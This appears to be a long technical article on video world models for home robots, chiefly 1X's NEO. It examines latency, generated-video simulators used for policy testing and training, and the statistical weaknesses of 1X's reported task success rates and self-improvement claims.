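NVIDIA cites 590 to 800 milliseconds per chunk for world action models that generate video and roughly 190 for Pi-0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence. It took these figures from the paper on Fast-WAM, the model that learns from video but generates none at run time. *Fast-WAM* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports 190 milliseconds for the model itself and 810 for a version that generates video before movements, both on a single RTX 5090D, a consumer GPU. So either Fast-WAM and Pi-0.5 are about equally fast, or NVIDIA attached the number to the wrong model.

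Fast-WAM is fast because its large video network runs only once, on the current image. After that, only a movement network with one billion parameters does any denoising. Ye and colleagues found that generating movements without video saved little time in DreamZero, because the same 14-billion-parameter network still had to run at every step.

A model that skips the video may do worse on new tasks. *Latent Action as Intention Enables Efficient Future Imagination for World Action Models* (2026) compares Fast-WAM with models that do predict the future, using matched implementations, and reports that Fast-WAM generalized less well. The gap was clearest with few robot demonstrations or with test scenes unlike those in the robot training data. NEO faces both conditions when it irons a shirt. The paper's model, LAWA, predicts a compact code for the coming change instead of images. In simulated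 kitchen tasks with few demonstrations, its success rate was 9.6 percentage points higher than Fast-WAM's. It also performed about as well as a joint model that generates video, with 42.9 percent lower latency.

A simulator can pause while a model computes, so simulated success rates usually don't reflect the effects of slow computation. Yuan and colleagues tested towel folding on a real robot and found that, among their own models, the slow video-first version succeeded most often, while Fast-WAM finished sooner. Pretrained Pi-0.5 succeeded more often and finished faster than both. A delay of 0.8 seconds evidently did little harm with towels, which mostly stay where the robot leaves them.

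Latency figures from different papers are only roughly comparable. *Faster-WAM* (2026) times seven models on the same type of GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory. Three of them, including Fast-WAM and LingBot-VA, didn't fit in that memory, so the researchers timed the parts of those models separately and added up the results. Their totals also leave out the time for preparing the input, transferring data and moving the robot. A home robot that relies on a distant server, as NEO does here, also has to wait for the network.

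Even so, models keep getting faster. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026) presents an open world action model with 7 billion parameters that runs up to 3.95 times as fast as the previous best open model on the RoboLab-120 benchmark. According to *Speculative Action Generation for World Action Models* (2026), models that have reduced the computation needed for video now spend most of their time denoising movements. The paper's method reduces how many denoising steps must run in sequence, without retraining.

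### What 1X would have to change

As of early December 2026, 1X doesn't appear to have published newer timings or a closed-loop version of the system. In January, 1X said replanning would help NEO with drift, hidden objects and recovery from mistakes.

Some of DreamZero's methods should work for any diffusion model, including 1X's. Reusing directions, compiling the network and lowering its precision don't change the model's design, though 1X may already do some of this to reach 11 seconds. DreamZero-Flash wouldn't work for 1X without changes, because 1X's inverse dynamics model needs finished frames.

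How much faster the system must become depends on how often NEO should look. If NEO carried out only the first 1.6 seconds of each clip, the length of a DreamZero chunk, before switching to a new one, the whole computation would have to fit into 1.6 seconds, 7.5 times faster than in January. Extracting movements would use one second of that, so 1X would have to speed up that part too, or extract only the movements NEO needs.

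Replanning mid-motion also requires more than one starting frame. A single picture of a hand above a cup doesn't show whether the hand is rising or falling, so a new clip might begin with a movement that jerks the arm to a stop. 1X plans to give the model a memory of earlier images, which would help. DreamZero and LingBot-VA 2.0 already have one.

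## Generated video as a place to train and test robots

Developers also use generated video in place of physical trials, to produce training data or evaluate a policy. Slow generation is less of a problem here because no robot is waiting for the video. A clip that takes 11 seconds to generate may still be quicker than setting up a table, running the robot and resetting the scene.

A simulator used for testing has to obey exact robot movements, whereas the January system obeys text. In a simulated test, the policy $\pi$ chooses movements from the latest image, and the simulator generates the image that those movements would produce:

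$$a_t \sim \pi(a \mid o_t, l), \qquad o_{t+1} \sim p(o \mid o_{\le t}, a_t)$$

After a number of these steps, a person or another network judges whether the attempt succeeded. Repeating this from many starting images gives a predicted success rate for the policy. If the simulator received the instruction $l$ instead of the movements $a_t$, the policy would not affect the video, and a clumsy policy would get the same score for "pull tissue" as a skilled one.

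### 1X's own simulators

1X built its 2024 simulator because it had trouble telling whether its robots were improving. A new policy might be better at some of 1,000 tasks and worse at others, and even an unchanged policy can get worse when the lighting or background changes. One of the company's shirt-folding models got worse over 50 days. Conventional physics simulators offer repeatable tests, but someone has to model every object by hand, and most are designed for rigid objects rather than soft ones such as clothes.

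The company trained the 2024 simulator on thousands of hours of recordings from EVE, an earlier humanoid. Given the same starting images but different movements, the simulator generated video of EVE going to the left door, going to the right door or playing an imaginary guitar. But objects sometimes vanished while the robot handled them, and in one clip a plate hung in the air after the robot let go. 1X released more than 100 hours of compressed robot video and offered $10,000 to the first team whose model got its prediction error down to a set level.

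1X's 2025 simulator also predicts whether the attempt will succeed. As 1X describes it, the model receives a few starting frames and a series of movements, and predicts a four-second clip in compressed form. It decodes this into images and a value for each moment. For training, 1X marked the final frame of each recorded attempt $+1$ for success or $-1$ for failure, and discounted the value backwards through the earlier frames. The usual formula for this is

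$$v_t = \gamma^{\,T-t}\, v_T, \qquad v_T \in \{+1, -1\},$$

with $\gamma$ slightly below 1, so frames close to the end get values close to the final result.

One of 1X's comparisons shows how literally the simulator follows movements. The real robot reached for a mug that the simulator had no information about. In the generated video, the hand made the same reach and closed on empty space.

1X measured how often the simulator correctly predicted success or failure on attempts it hadn't trained on. Guessing would be right half the time. On a task in which EVE moves an object between shelf compartments, accuracy was 63.06 percent after training on that task alone. It rose to 71.17 percent when 1X added a dataset almost seven times as large from a different task, in which EVE drops objects into an opening. Accuracy on the object-dropping task and on a task in which NEO loads an air fryer also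 improved as 1X increased the training data for each from 10 to 100 percent of what it had. With little data, the simulator showed NEO pulling the entire air fryer off the counter, but with more data it showed only the tray coming out. The simulator still performed poorly on objects that weren't in its training data, such as a potted plant.

An accuracy of about 70 percent is poor for judging one attempt, but it may be enough to compare two policies over many attempts. 1X says such a simulator can pick the better policy 90 percent of the time if their real success rates differ by 15 points. It doesn't say how many attempts this takes, but a rough calculation is possible. Suppose the simulator misjudges 30 percent of successes and 30 percent of failures. A policy with a real success rate $R$ then gets the predicted rate

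$$\hat R = 0.7R + 0.3(1-R) = 0.3 + 0.4R,$$

which shrinks a 15-point gap to six points. For policies that succeed about half the time, choosing correctly 90 percent of the time would take about 230 generated attempts per policy, compared with about 35 physical trials. Each generated attempt is worth much less than a physical trial, but a company with enough GPUs can run hundreds of them overnight.

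1X also compared the simulator's scores with physical runs of the object-dropping task. When one saved version of a policy scored much higher than another in the simulator, it was likely to do better on the robot too, though not by the same margin. The simulator also correctly gave higher scores to a policy with a larger image encoder and to one that received the robot's joint positions. 1X ran these physical trials double-blind, a precaution it didn't take in January 2026. It published curves rather than a correlation coefficient, so the match is hard to compare with other groups' results.

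The most useful training data were recordings of policies acting on their own, especially when they failed. Without failures in the training data, the simulator made tasks look too easy. Objects shifted to where the robot could handle them more easily, and the simulator was wrong about how close a hand had to be to grasp something. Failures staged by teleoperators didn't help, because they were too unlike a policy's real mistakes.

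### Making training data

DreamGen uses the same two kinds of model as the January system, but only to prepare training data before the robot starts work. It first tunes a video model on recordings of the robot. Given photographs and written instructions, the model then generates clips of the robot doing each task. An inverse dynamics model labels the clips with movements, and DreamGen trains an ordinary policy on the labelled clips. The video model can follow text here because the goal is to generate successful examples, and there is no policy to test yet.

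Jang and colleagues tuned the video model on 2,884 recordings of the GR1 humanoid picking things up and putting them down. They generated 50 clips for each of 14 tasks with new verbs, such as ironing and pouring, and trained NVIDIA's GR00T N1, a VLA, on those clips alone. It scored 43.2 percent on average, compared with 11.2 percent when trained on the original recordings. Some of the 11.2 percent came from partial credit, such as half a point for picking up the bottle in the pouring task. Results varied a lot between tasks. Ironing rose from 0 to 20 percent, using a vacuum cleaner from 0 to 55, and pouring from 40 to 55.

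In a second experiment, the team took photographs in new places and used them as starting frames, without collecting any robot recordings there. Across 13 tasks, average success rose from 0 to 28.5 percent.

These results support 1X's central idea, since the robot recordings contained only picking and placing and the new behaviours came through the video model. DreamGen also avoids the 12-second wait, because the finished policy generates no video and can respond to new camera images. But a new task requires new clips and more training, whereas NEO can attempt a new prompt straight away.

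Generating the clips also takes a lot of computing. Jang and colleagues needed 54 hours on 1,500 GPUs to produce 240,000 samples for a simulated benchmark, or about 20 GPU-minutes each. At that rate, 50 clips for one new task would take about 17 GPU-hours. That is manageable for a single task such as ironing, but less so for every chore in every customer's home.

Another way to make training data is to have a person steer a simulated robot. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (Wang, Syed and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator that responds to a keyboard or a hand-held control device. The operator sees a generated mug and moves a generated gripper towards it, with no real mug or gripper in front of them. The computer saves the images and commands in the same format as ordinary teleoperation data.

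This only works if the video keeps up with the operator. The simulator generates 15 frames per second on one consumer GPU, at a resolution of just 128 by 128 pixels. It predicts one frame at a time with a consistency model, a relative of diffusion models that needs very few denoising steps. Because each prediction becomes input for later ones, small errors could build up. The researchers added a little noise to the earlier frames during training so the model would learn to handle imperfect input. The video stayed stable for more than ten minutes.

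To test the data, the researchers trained policies on 100 demonstrations per task, either all from the simulator or all from the real robot, and on mixtures of the two. The policies included the VLA Pi-0.5 and two smaller models without a vision-language backbone, Diffusion Policy and ACT.

| Policy | Average score with simulated demonstrations | Average score with real demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
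| Diffusion Policy | 87.9% | 90.3% |
| ACT | 76.2% | 73.6% |
| Pi-0.5 | 73.1% | 88.8% |

Wang and colleagues call simulated and real data comparable. That is fair for Diffusion Policy and ACT, but Pi-0.5 scored almost 16 points lower with simulated data. Chance could account for some of the gap, since each task had ten physical trials, but Pi-0.5's score generally rose as the share of real data increased.

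The simulator also needs data from a real robot. For each physical task, it learned from about 600 recordings of a person moving the robot around, which took around six hours to collect, and it replaced 100 demonstrations. The recordings are easier to make than demonstrations because nobody has to complete the task, but the simulator only saves robot time if its developers use it for many more demonstrations or for testing as well.

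### Testing policies in Veo

Google DeepMind has run one of the larger comparisons between simulated and physical tests. For *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) tuned the video model Veo 2 on a large set of robot recordings. The model takes a picture of the scene and a series of future robot poses, and generates what four cameras would show. It generates all four views as one tiled image, which helps keep them consistent when an arm hides an object from one camera.

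The team tested eight versions of a VLA on a two-armed robot, using 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Some instructions contained typos or were in Spanish. Each simulated attempt lasted eight seconds, and people judged whether it succeeded. Across these and later experiments, the team ran more than 1,600 physical trials to check the predictions.

They used two measures of agreement. The Pearson correlation is 1 when predicted and real success rates lie on a rising straight line. The second measure, mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), penalizes a simulator for putting policies in the wrong order. For two policies $i$ and $j$, the penalty is

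$$d_{ij} = \begin{cases} |R_i - R_j| & \text{if the simulator reverses their order} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad \text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_j d_{ij}$$

where $R_i$ is the real success rate of policy $i$. Suppose three policies really succeed 80, 60 and 55 percent of the time. If the simulator swaps the last two, the largest penalties are 0, 0.05 and 0.05, and the MMRV is about 0.03. If it swaps the first two instead, the MMRV is about 0.13, because a developer who trusted it would choose a much worse policy.

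The simulator ranked the eight versions accurately, and its predicted success rates correlated strongly with the real ones but were too low. Without failure data, 1X's simulator overestimated success rates. Wang and colleagues' simulator slightly overestimated them on three of the four tasks they checked. Because the error can go in either direction, developers can't correct for it by always subtracting a few points.

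Choromanski and colleagues then tested unfamiliar scenes. They used an image-editing model to change the overhead picture, for example by adding a pink brush to a scene with a banana, and a second tuned version of Veo to generate the matching views from the other cameras. If the robot was meant to handle the new object, they changed the instruction to name it. They also recreated the edited scenes with real objects and repeated the tests. The simulator correctly predicted that, for the team's best policy, a new background would hurt performance more than an extra soft toy on the table, and that a new object to handle would hurt it most.

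Across the four kinds of change, the correlation for this policy was 0.86 and the MMRV was 0.06. With only four conditions, unrelated numbers would show a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, about one time in seven. Comparisons of five policies under each kind of change also showed strong correlations, especially for backgrounds and extra objects. All five policies did badly when the object to be handled was new, so there was little difference between them to predict.

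The videos also showed why the policy failed. When the instruction was to put the pink brush in a bowl, the robot often reached for a more familiar object, such as the banana. From a success rate alone, the developers couldn't have known that they needed to work on instruction following rather than grasping.

Simulated tests are especially useful when a physical one could hurt someone. In one generated scene, a person's hand was close to a red block and the robot was told, "Quick, grab the red block!" Its gripper touched the hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop that had scissors lying on it. The team reproduced both scenes with props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe way. Simulated tests can reveal such cases with little effort, but passing them doesn't prove that a policy is safe, because they cover only the scenes someone thought to generate.

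### Practice by reinforcement learning

A policy can also practise inside generated video. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different movements, scores the results and makes the successful movements more likely. Inside a world model, the policy proposes movements, the model generates their consequences, and a reward model gives the attempt a score $\hat R$. A basic version of the update to the policy's weights $\theta$ follows the direction

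$$\mathbb{E}\Big[(\hat R - \bar R)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, l)\Big],$$

where $\bar R$ is the average score. Movements from better-than-average attempts become more likely and the others less likely. On a physical robot, thousands of such attempts would mean thousands of resets and possibly some broken cups.

*GroundedDream* (2026) reports a test of this on a physical two-armed robot. The researchers first trained a world action model as the robot's policy on a small set of demonstrations, and trained the simulator on 80 recordings of the real robot. The policy then practised in two versions of the simulator, one before and one after a correction meant to make its physics more realistic. Across four tasks, practice in the corrected simulator raised the success rate on the real robot by 20.0 percentage points over the starting policy, 12.0 points more than practice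 in the uncorrected version did. More than half of the gain therefore depended on the correction rather than on practice alone.

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* presents Dreamer 4, an agent that learned long Minecraft tasks by practising in a video world model. Minecraft has no slippery cups or crumpled paper, so the model has less contact physics to get wrong than it would in a kitchen.

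Embo, a start-up whose team worked on Dreamer, plans to apply the idea to humanoids. In its launch post of 23 November, Embo (2026) said it would train one model from scratch on internet video, tune it on data from its own robots, and then have it practise in imagined scenarios. It has raised $110 million but hasn't published any robot results. Like 1X, Embo treats internet video as a source of general physical knowledge, but it expects reliable skill to come from practice. 1X's January system has no practice stage, although 1X said in 2024 that it aimed to train policies in a learned simulator.

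### Choosing among imagined futures

A robot can also use a world model while it works by predicting several futures and choosing one. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes et al., 2025) did this with a model from Meta that predicts the internal features of a frozen image encoder instead of generating video. The model can therefore ignore details such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree.

The robot receives a picture of the goal instead of a written instruction. The program looks for the movements whose predicted result is closest to that picture:

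$$a^*_{1:T} = \arg\min_{a_{1:T}} \big\| P(a_{1:T};\, q_t, z_t) - z_g \big\|_1$$

Here $z_t$ and $z_g$ are the features of the current and goal images, $q_t$ is the position of the robot's gripper, and $P$ is the prediction. The program samples many series of movements at random, keeps the best ones, and samples new ones near them. After several rounds, the robot carries out only the first movement, takes a new picture and plans again. This closed-loop control, like policy testing, only works if the model's predictions match the movements it is given.

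Assran and colleagues pretrained the encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, then trained the predictor on less than 62 hours of robot recordings from DROID, including failed attempts. 1X used more hours than that to tune its video model. None of the DROID recordings came from the two labs where the researchers tested the robot. In three reaching tests, the gripper ended up within four centimetres of its goal, which is close enough to approach a cup but not to pinch a tissue. Picking and placing also required three goal pictures, including one of the robot already holding the object, which a person at home would find hard to supply.

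The robotics company Sereact uses imagined futures in warehouses. Its system generates several candidates in compressed form, and a separate network scores each one. Aida, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Cortex 2.0*, define the score of candidate $j$ as

$$S_j = \Delta p_j - \lambda \rho_j + \beta d_j,$$

where $\Delta p_j$ is the predicted progress, $\rho_j$ the risk of a failure along the way and $d_j$ the probability of finishing the task. The constants $\lambda$ and $\beta$ set how much risk and completion count. A future in which a shoe reaches the right bin after scraping along its edge can therefore lose to a slower but cleaner one. Sereact trained the scoring network on real warehouse attempts with known outcomes.

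Cortex 2.0's world model generates candidate futures from the current view and the task, starting each from different noise, whereas V-JEPA 2 predicts the results of proposed movements. The robot's policy then tries to achieve the highest-scoring future. This is closer to 1X's choice among eight clips than to a test of particular movements, so a future can score well even if the policy can't achieve it.

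With one candidate, the success rate was 96.2 percent and each step took 310 milliseconds. With 30 candidates, success rose to 99.6 percent, but each step took 9.2 seconds. Reducing failures from 38 to four per thousand is a big improvement in a warehouse, but the robot would be almost as slow to start as NEO. Aida and colleagues used only two candidates in their main tests.

Cortex 2.0 sorted 98 percent of screws correctly, compared with 40 percent for Pi-0.5. Comparing predicted futures probably doesn't explain most of that gap, because Cortex 2.0 already did very well with a single candidate. Sereact had also trained Cortex 2.0 on more than 25,000 hours of warehouse recordings, which Pi-0.5 didn't have.

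### When the simulator is wrong about contact

Small errors matter most when a robot touches something. If a simulated finger stops a few millimetres short of a cup and the cup moves anyway, every later frame shows a success that couldn't have happened. Choromanski and colleagues saw a new object appear from nowhere while the gripper was handling another, and say that contact with small objects remains difficult for their simulator.

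For a policy $\pi$, the predicted success rate is the real rate plus some error:

$$\hat R(\pi) = R(\pi) + e(\pi)$$

If the error were the same for every policy, the ranking would still be correct. But some policies fail in ways that the simulator is more likely to miss. In the earlier calculation with 30 percent errors, policies with real success rates of 50 and 65 percent got predicted rates of 50 and 56 percent. Now suppose the weaker policy mostly fails by closing its fingers slightly too early, and the simulator mistakes 45 percent of those failures for successes. Its predicted rate becomes

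$$0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.45 \times 0.5 = 57.5\%,$$

and the weaker policy wins. Running more simulated attempts only makes the wrong answer look more certain.

Reinforcement learning makes this worse because it can increase $\hat R$ by increasing the error. If a simulated tissue jumps the last centimetre into the robot's fingers, a policy earns the full reward even when it stops a centimetre short. It may then learn to stop short every time, and a physical robot would miss the tissue. *PlayWorld* (2026) links small contact errors to both inconsistent rankings and unstable reinforcement learning. As a remedy, it lets robots play on their own and records many kinds of contact, including ones that a demonstrator wouldn't produce.

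Researchers usually check simulated results by running the same policies on a physical robot and calculating the correlation and MMRV. These measures are more reliable when the comparison includes more policies and trials. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) compares three policies on three tasks, with five physical trials and 11 simulated ones for each combination. A random ranking of three policies is right one time in six, and five trials give only a rough estimate of a policy's real performance. The Veo evaluation, with eight policies and 80 scenes, is much stronger evidence. Predicted success rates can be wrong even when the correlation is perfect, for example if every prediction is 20 points too low. An error like that doesn't affect the choice between two policies, but it matters when deciding whether a robot is reliable enough to sell.

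A good match on existing policies is also weak evidence that the simulator will be accurate for a policy that has since practised in it. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, explains that a fixed simulator fails most often in situations that only the changed policy reaches. It describes World-VLA-Loop, a system that addresses this by recording the updated policy and training the simulator further on those recordings. For example, if the policy has learned to stop short of the tissue, training on recordings of it failing on a real robot would correct the simulator so that the tissue stays in the box.

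## What 1X measured

1X tested the January system on eight tasks: grabbing a bag of chips, steaming a shirt, ironing a shirt, opening a sliding door, using a watering can, scrubbing a dish, drawing a smiley face and pouring cereal. NEO attempted each task 30 times, and the system generated only one clip per attempt.

1X reused six tasks in its ablations and says that only one of them, grabbing chips, was in-distribution. The ablations left out drawing and pouring, which were almost certainly also outside the distribution of the robot data, since the video model's recordings of NEO show almost only picking and placing.

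The chart of results prints a success rate for only two tasks, drawing a smiley and pouring cereal, and both are zero. That fits the text of the post, which says drawing and pouring remain difficult. The neighbouring bar, scrubbing a dish, can't be one of the zeros, because the full model sometimes succeeded at that task in the ablations. Readers have to estimate the success rates for the other six tasks from the bar heights. 1X describes the rates as "stable".

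Thirty trials give a rough estimate at best. If NEO succeeded in 15 of 30, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 33 to 67 percent. A score of zero is also less final than it looks. The highest true rate $p$ that would still produce 30 straight failures one time in 20 is given by

$$(1-p)^{30} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/30} \approx 0.095.$$

So NEO might be able to pour cereal almost one time in ten. The chart doesn't show this because its error bars are one standard error, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/30}$, calculated from the observed success rate. The formula gives zero when there are no successes, so the two results look perfectly certain.

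NEO also can't have done all that the task names suggest. Each attempt used one five-second clip, so "iron shirt" presumably means a stroke or two with the iron.

### Choosing the best of eight clips

1X gives success rates above zero as numbers only in its study of the tissue task. NEO pulled out a tissue in 30 percent of attempts when the system generated one clip, and in 45 percent when the system generated eight in parallel and NEO carried out the best one. A person apparently chose the best clip, since 1X mentions automatic selection only as a possibility.

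1X doesn't give the number of trials. It can't have been 30 for the eight-clip setting, because 45 percent of 30 is 13.5. The smallest number that fits both rates is 20, with six successes for one clip and nine for eight clips. In that case the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.30 \times 0.70}{20} + \frac{0.45 \times 0.55}{20}} \approx 0.15,$$

or 15 percentage points, the same size as the gain. If the extra clips made no difference at all, a gap this large in one direction or the other would still appear about 40 percent of the time. Even 60 trials per setting would leave the gain below two standard errors. To detect a real improvement of this size reliably, 1X would need about 160 trials per setting.

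Suppose the gain is real. It is still much smaller than eight tries could give. If each clip had an independent 30 percent chance of working, and the person choosing could always recognize one that would work, NEO would fail only when all eight were bad:

$$1 - (1 - 0.30)^8 \approx 0.94$$

The gap between 94 and 45 percent is hard to explain by chance. With nine successes in 20 trials, the highest plausible true rate is about 66 percent.

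Part of the shortfall may come from clips failing for the same reason. All eight start from the same picture and two words, so if the box stands at an awkward distance, every clip may get that distance wrong. The person choosing also probably can't tell which of the good-looking clips will work, because depth errors are hard to see.

A simple model fits both numbers. Let $g$ be the share of clips that look good and $s$ the chance that a good-looking clip works on the robot, and assume that bad-looking clips never work, which is close to what 1X found. Then

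$$g\,s = 0.30, \qquad \big(1-(1-g)^8\big)\,s = 0.45,$$

which gives $g \approx 0.67$ and $s \approx 0.45$. A third of the clips would be visibly wrong, like the ones in which NEO lifts the whole box, and more than half of the good-looking ones would fail anyway. Choosing between two clips would already raise success to 40 percent, while choosing among a hundred would leave it at 45. The inputs are too uncertain for these figures to be more than an illustration. But 1X says that it studied "between one and eight" generations, so it may have intermediate results that would show whether the curve flattens this early.

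Other groups have measured both problems more directly. *Verify2Act* (2026), which tests a method for checking a robot's plan before it is carried out, separates bad plans from bad execution. Across four methods, 93 to 100 percent of plans would have reached the goal if every skill had worked, but the robot completed only 62 to 83 percent of the individual steps. Those plans are sequences of ready-made skills, not videos, but the results show that choosing better plans can help only a little once most plans are right.

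*Hindsight Unlocks Robot Test-Time Compute* (2026) trains a program called a verifier to rank proposed movements before the robot makes them. In the better version, a second program first learns to recognize success in recordings of finished attempts, and its judgments then serve as extra training data for the verifier. Starting from 16 labelled attempts, this version raised the success rate from 47.5 percent with one proposed movement to 69.0 percent with the full set. A verifier trained on the labels alone reached 59.6 percent.

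More candidates could also lower the success rate. With a neural network verifier trained on the labels alone, success peaked at two candidates and then fell to 43.7 percent, below the rate for choosing at random. A larger set is more likely to contain a bad plan that the verifier scores too highly.

The same paper shows that choosing actions from generated video can fail. In a pushing task, one program identified the best action in all 48 scenes when it saw futures rendered by a simulator. With futures generated by DreamDojo, it found the best action 27.1 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The program could choose well, but the generated futures didn't contain the differences it needed to tell the actions apart. 1X's clips may reveal even less about which reach will miss, because they are guided by text, while DreamDojo's are guided by robot movements.

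### What the tests leave out

Nobody scored the ablation trials blind, and 1X doesn't mention blind scoring for its other tests. Blind scoring matters little for a sliding door, which is either open or shut. For ironing or watering, someone has to decide how flat the cloth must be or how much water may land beside the pot, and 1X hasn't published its criteria. A scorer who knows that the system generated eight clips instead of one might also be more willing to count a half-pulled tissue as a success. 1X could easily have avoided this risk by having someone score the recordings without knowing which version produced them.

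1X also didn't compare its system with a VLA trained on the same robot recordings and run on the same tasks, though it presents the system as an alternative to such policies. A VLA might have scored zero on ironing, which would strongly support the company's case. It might also have opened the sliding door as often as the World Model did, since reaching for a handle resembles reaching for an object. NVIDIA ran such comparisons for DreamZero.

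The tests also stop at five seconds. A one-minute chore would take 12 clips, and if each one succeeded 90 percent of the time and any failure ended the chore, NEO would finish it in

$$0.9^{12} \approx 28\%$$

of attempts. Taking a new picture between clips would allow some recoveries, but 1X hasn't tested that.

1X chose the tasks, ran the trials and judged the results. No one outside 1X has published trials of the January system, and outsiders can't reproduce 1X's trials without its model. The announcement video shows other tasks, but 1X gives no success rates for them. A video of one success shows that the robot can do the task, but the robot may have failed many times first.

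*RobotAPO* (2026), which presents a way to train video models to generate physically plausible robot clips, reports a similar test more fully than 1X did. The same program extracted movements from 51 clips for each of five methods, and a real robot carried out all 255 without filtering or correction. The paper's own method succeeded in 33 of 51 trials, or 64.7 percent, compared with 33.3 percent for ordinary fine-tuning. The paper also gives 95 percent confidence intervals, which for its own method run from about 51 to 76 percent. The counts show that its lead over the best outside model, at 62.7 percent, was a single trial. However, the task was only picking and placing, while 1X's tests covered far more varied and difficult behaviour.

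### Can NEO improve from its own attempts?

1X argues in its post that low success rates are enough for now, because "nonzero success across a broad set of tasks" lets NEO start improving by itself. NEO would try tasks, the attempts would be evaluated, and 1X would train the system on the results. 1X's press release went further and called the system the starting point of NEO's ability to "teach itself to master nearly anything".

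The argument works in principle. Suppose NEO scrubs a dish successfully once in 30 attempts, and 1X trains the video model only on recordings of the successes. The model then has its first examples of NEO scrubbing and should generate good clips of it more often, which leads to more successes in the next round. The inverse dynamics model can learn from the failures as well as the successes.

This version of the loop keeps only successful attempts, so it gets nothing from a task that NEO always fails. It therefore matters whether NEO's true success rate at pouring cereal is zero or 5 percent, but 30 trials are too few to tell. A robot that succeeds 5 percent of the time has about a one-in-five chance of failing 30 times in a row.

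Low success rates also make the loop slow. At one success in 30, collecting 50 successes takes about 1,500 attempts. With 12 seconds of computing and five of movement per attempt, that is about seven hours of robot time, not counting the time needed to put the dish back and make it dirty again. In a fleet of 1,000, each robot would need only one or two attempts, but owners may not want their dishes used for practice.

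The harder problem is deciding which attempts succeeded. A person can watch every recording, but then people are still supervising each step of the learning. An automatic judge makes mistakes, and these matter most when success is rare. If a judge is right about 95 percent of successes and 95 percent of failures, the share of accepted attempts that really succeeded is

$$\frac{0.95\,p}{0.95\,p + 0.05\,(1-p)},$$

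where $p$ is the robot's success rate.

| Robot's success rate | Attempts needed for 50 successes | Share of accepted attempts that really succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 111 | 94% |
| 30% | 167 | 89% |
| 10% | 500 | 68% |
| 3.3% (one in 30) | 1,500 | 40% |
| 1% | 5,000 | 16% |

For pulling a tissue, such a judge would be good enough. For a task that NEO manages once in 30 attempts, most of the recordings the judge accepted would be failures. The accepted recordings would still contain 12 times the original share of successes, so training on them might help. But a judge's mistakes follow patterns. If it tends to accept attempts in which NEO pinches the tissue without pulling it free, the system will learn to pinch and stop. 1X ignores this possibility when it says that NEO "can only improve from here".

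*RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) presents a judge of about this quality, an open vision-language model that takes the instruction and ten frames of an attempt and estimates the probability that the robot succeeded. After training on 52,598 recorded attempts, the model reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures) of 95.2 percent on new recordings from the same model of robot.

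The judge was less reliable on robots and laboratories that were missing from its training data. On these, it scored a random success above a random failure 89 percent of the time. The model it started from did so 90 percent of the time without the extra training. A judge for NEO would therefore probably need many labelled recordings of NEO, including unusual chores in different homes.

1X's 2025 simulator, which estimates the likelihood of success, is also a candidate for judging attempts. 1X describes using it to explore what other policies would do in situations where one had failed. Its accuracy was only about 70 percent on one of the tasks 1X reported. If 30 percent of attempts succeed, a judge with that accuracy would accept as many failures as successes. 1X could probably build a more accurate judge, because judging a finished recording should be easier than predicting a result from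 planned movements.

Experiments on other robots support the idea that a robot can improve from its own attempts. *Self-Improving Loops for Visual Robotic Planning* (Luo, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is the closest to 1X's proposal. Its robot follows plans generated by a video model, and the researchers then update the model on recordings of what the robot did. Over several rounds, performance rose on tasks missing from the model's initial robot training. The tests covered a range of simulated tasks and two tasks with a real arm. The method worked even without scores from people or expert-quality demonstrations, the condition 1X cares about most. But the loop improves one chosen task at a time, and two tasks with a laboratory arm don't show that it would work for any chore in any home.

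In *Robot Self-Improvement via Human-Video Dynamics Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) raised success from 40 to 81 percent across seven real tasks with models they had pretrained on video of people. Their method also learns from failed attempts. The models generate corrective movements, predict where each would lead and rank them, and the best become training data. NEO would need something like this for tasks it rarely succeeds at.

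The robots had an easier starting point than NEO, however. According to the accompanying paper, *Learning from Failure* (2026), their collection of successful attempts began with teleoperated demonstrations, and they then improved without human help. 1X wants to start the loop for ironing or scrubbing without any demonstrations on NEO.

A 1X spokesperson told TechCrunch that the robots send back video linked to prompts, which the company uses to improve the shared model before sending the new version to the robots. The spokesperson said 1X wasn't claiming that today's robots could do a new task right after capturing video and receiving a prompt. This account may describe the robots that customers get rather than the one in the January tests, but it means that "teach itself" involves a training run at the company.

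### Results since January

1X hasn't published an experiment in which NEO improves this way, and it doesn't appear to have published new success rates for the World Model either. In August 2026, the January post was still the first item on 1X's research page.

When it opened the World Model Lab in June, 1X (2026) said that its advances had let NEO carry out "completely unseen tasks", but gave no new measurements. 1X still planned for NEO to learn from its own attempts. The lab's list of training data also includes "dexterous remote operated robot data", so 1X evidently expects teleoperation to remain useful.

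In July the company presented new hands for NEO with 25 joints that can each sense and control force. 1X's *NEO's Hands* (2026) shows the robot pouring tea, installing a light bulb and picking up coins. Pouring tea looks like progress after the cereal result, but 1X gives no success rates and doesn't say which clips show the robot acting on its own. *1X NEO机器人手部大升级* (钟, 2026), an article on the Chinese site IT168, cites a WIRED interview as saying that engineers had preprogrammed some of the movements or steered them remotely. Vargas (2026) concluded in *Home robots can already walk* that the hands still need reliable autonomy before NEO can handle everyday chores.

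The new hands could remove some causes of failure. They detect when an object starts to slip, which NEO can't do from the single camera frame its plan is based on, and fingertip readings might help an automatic judge decide whether NEO is holding the tissue. The new hands also make the January success rates a poorer guide to the robots 1X now plans to ship. The inverse dynamics model learned from recordings of the old hands, so 1X has to retrain it for the new ones and repeat the tests.

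## What comparisons with other robot policies found

1X hasn't tested its system against a VLA, but several other groups have compared video-based policies with VLAs. A test that isolated the effect of video pretraining would compare two policies of the same size and design, trained on the same robot data, with one starting from a video model and the other from a vision-language model. Nobody appears to have published exactly that test, and the policies in every comparison so far also differed in some other way.

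### DreamZero against two VLAs

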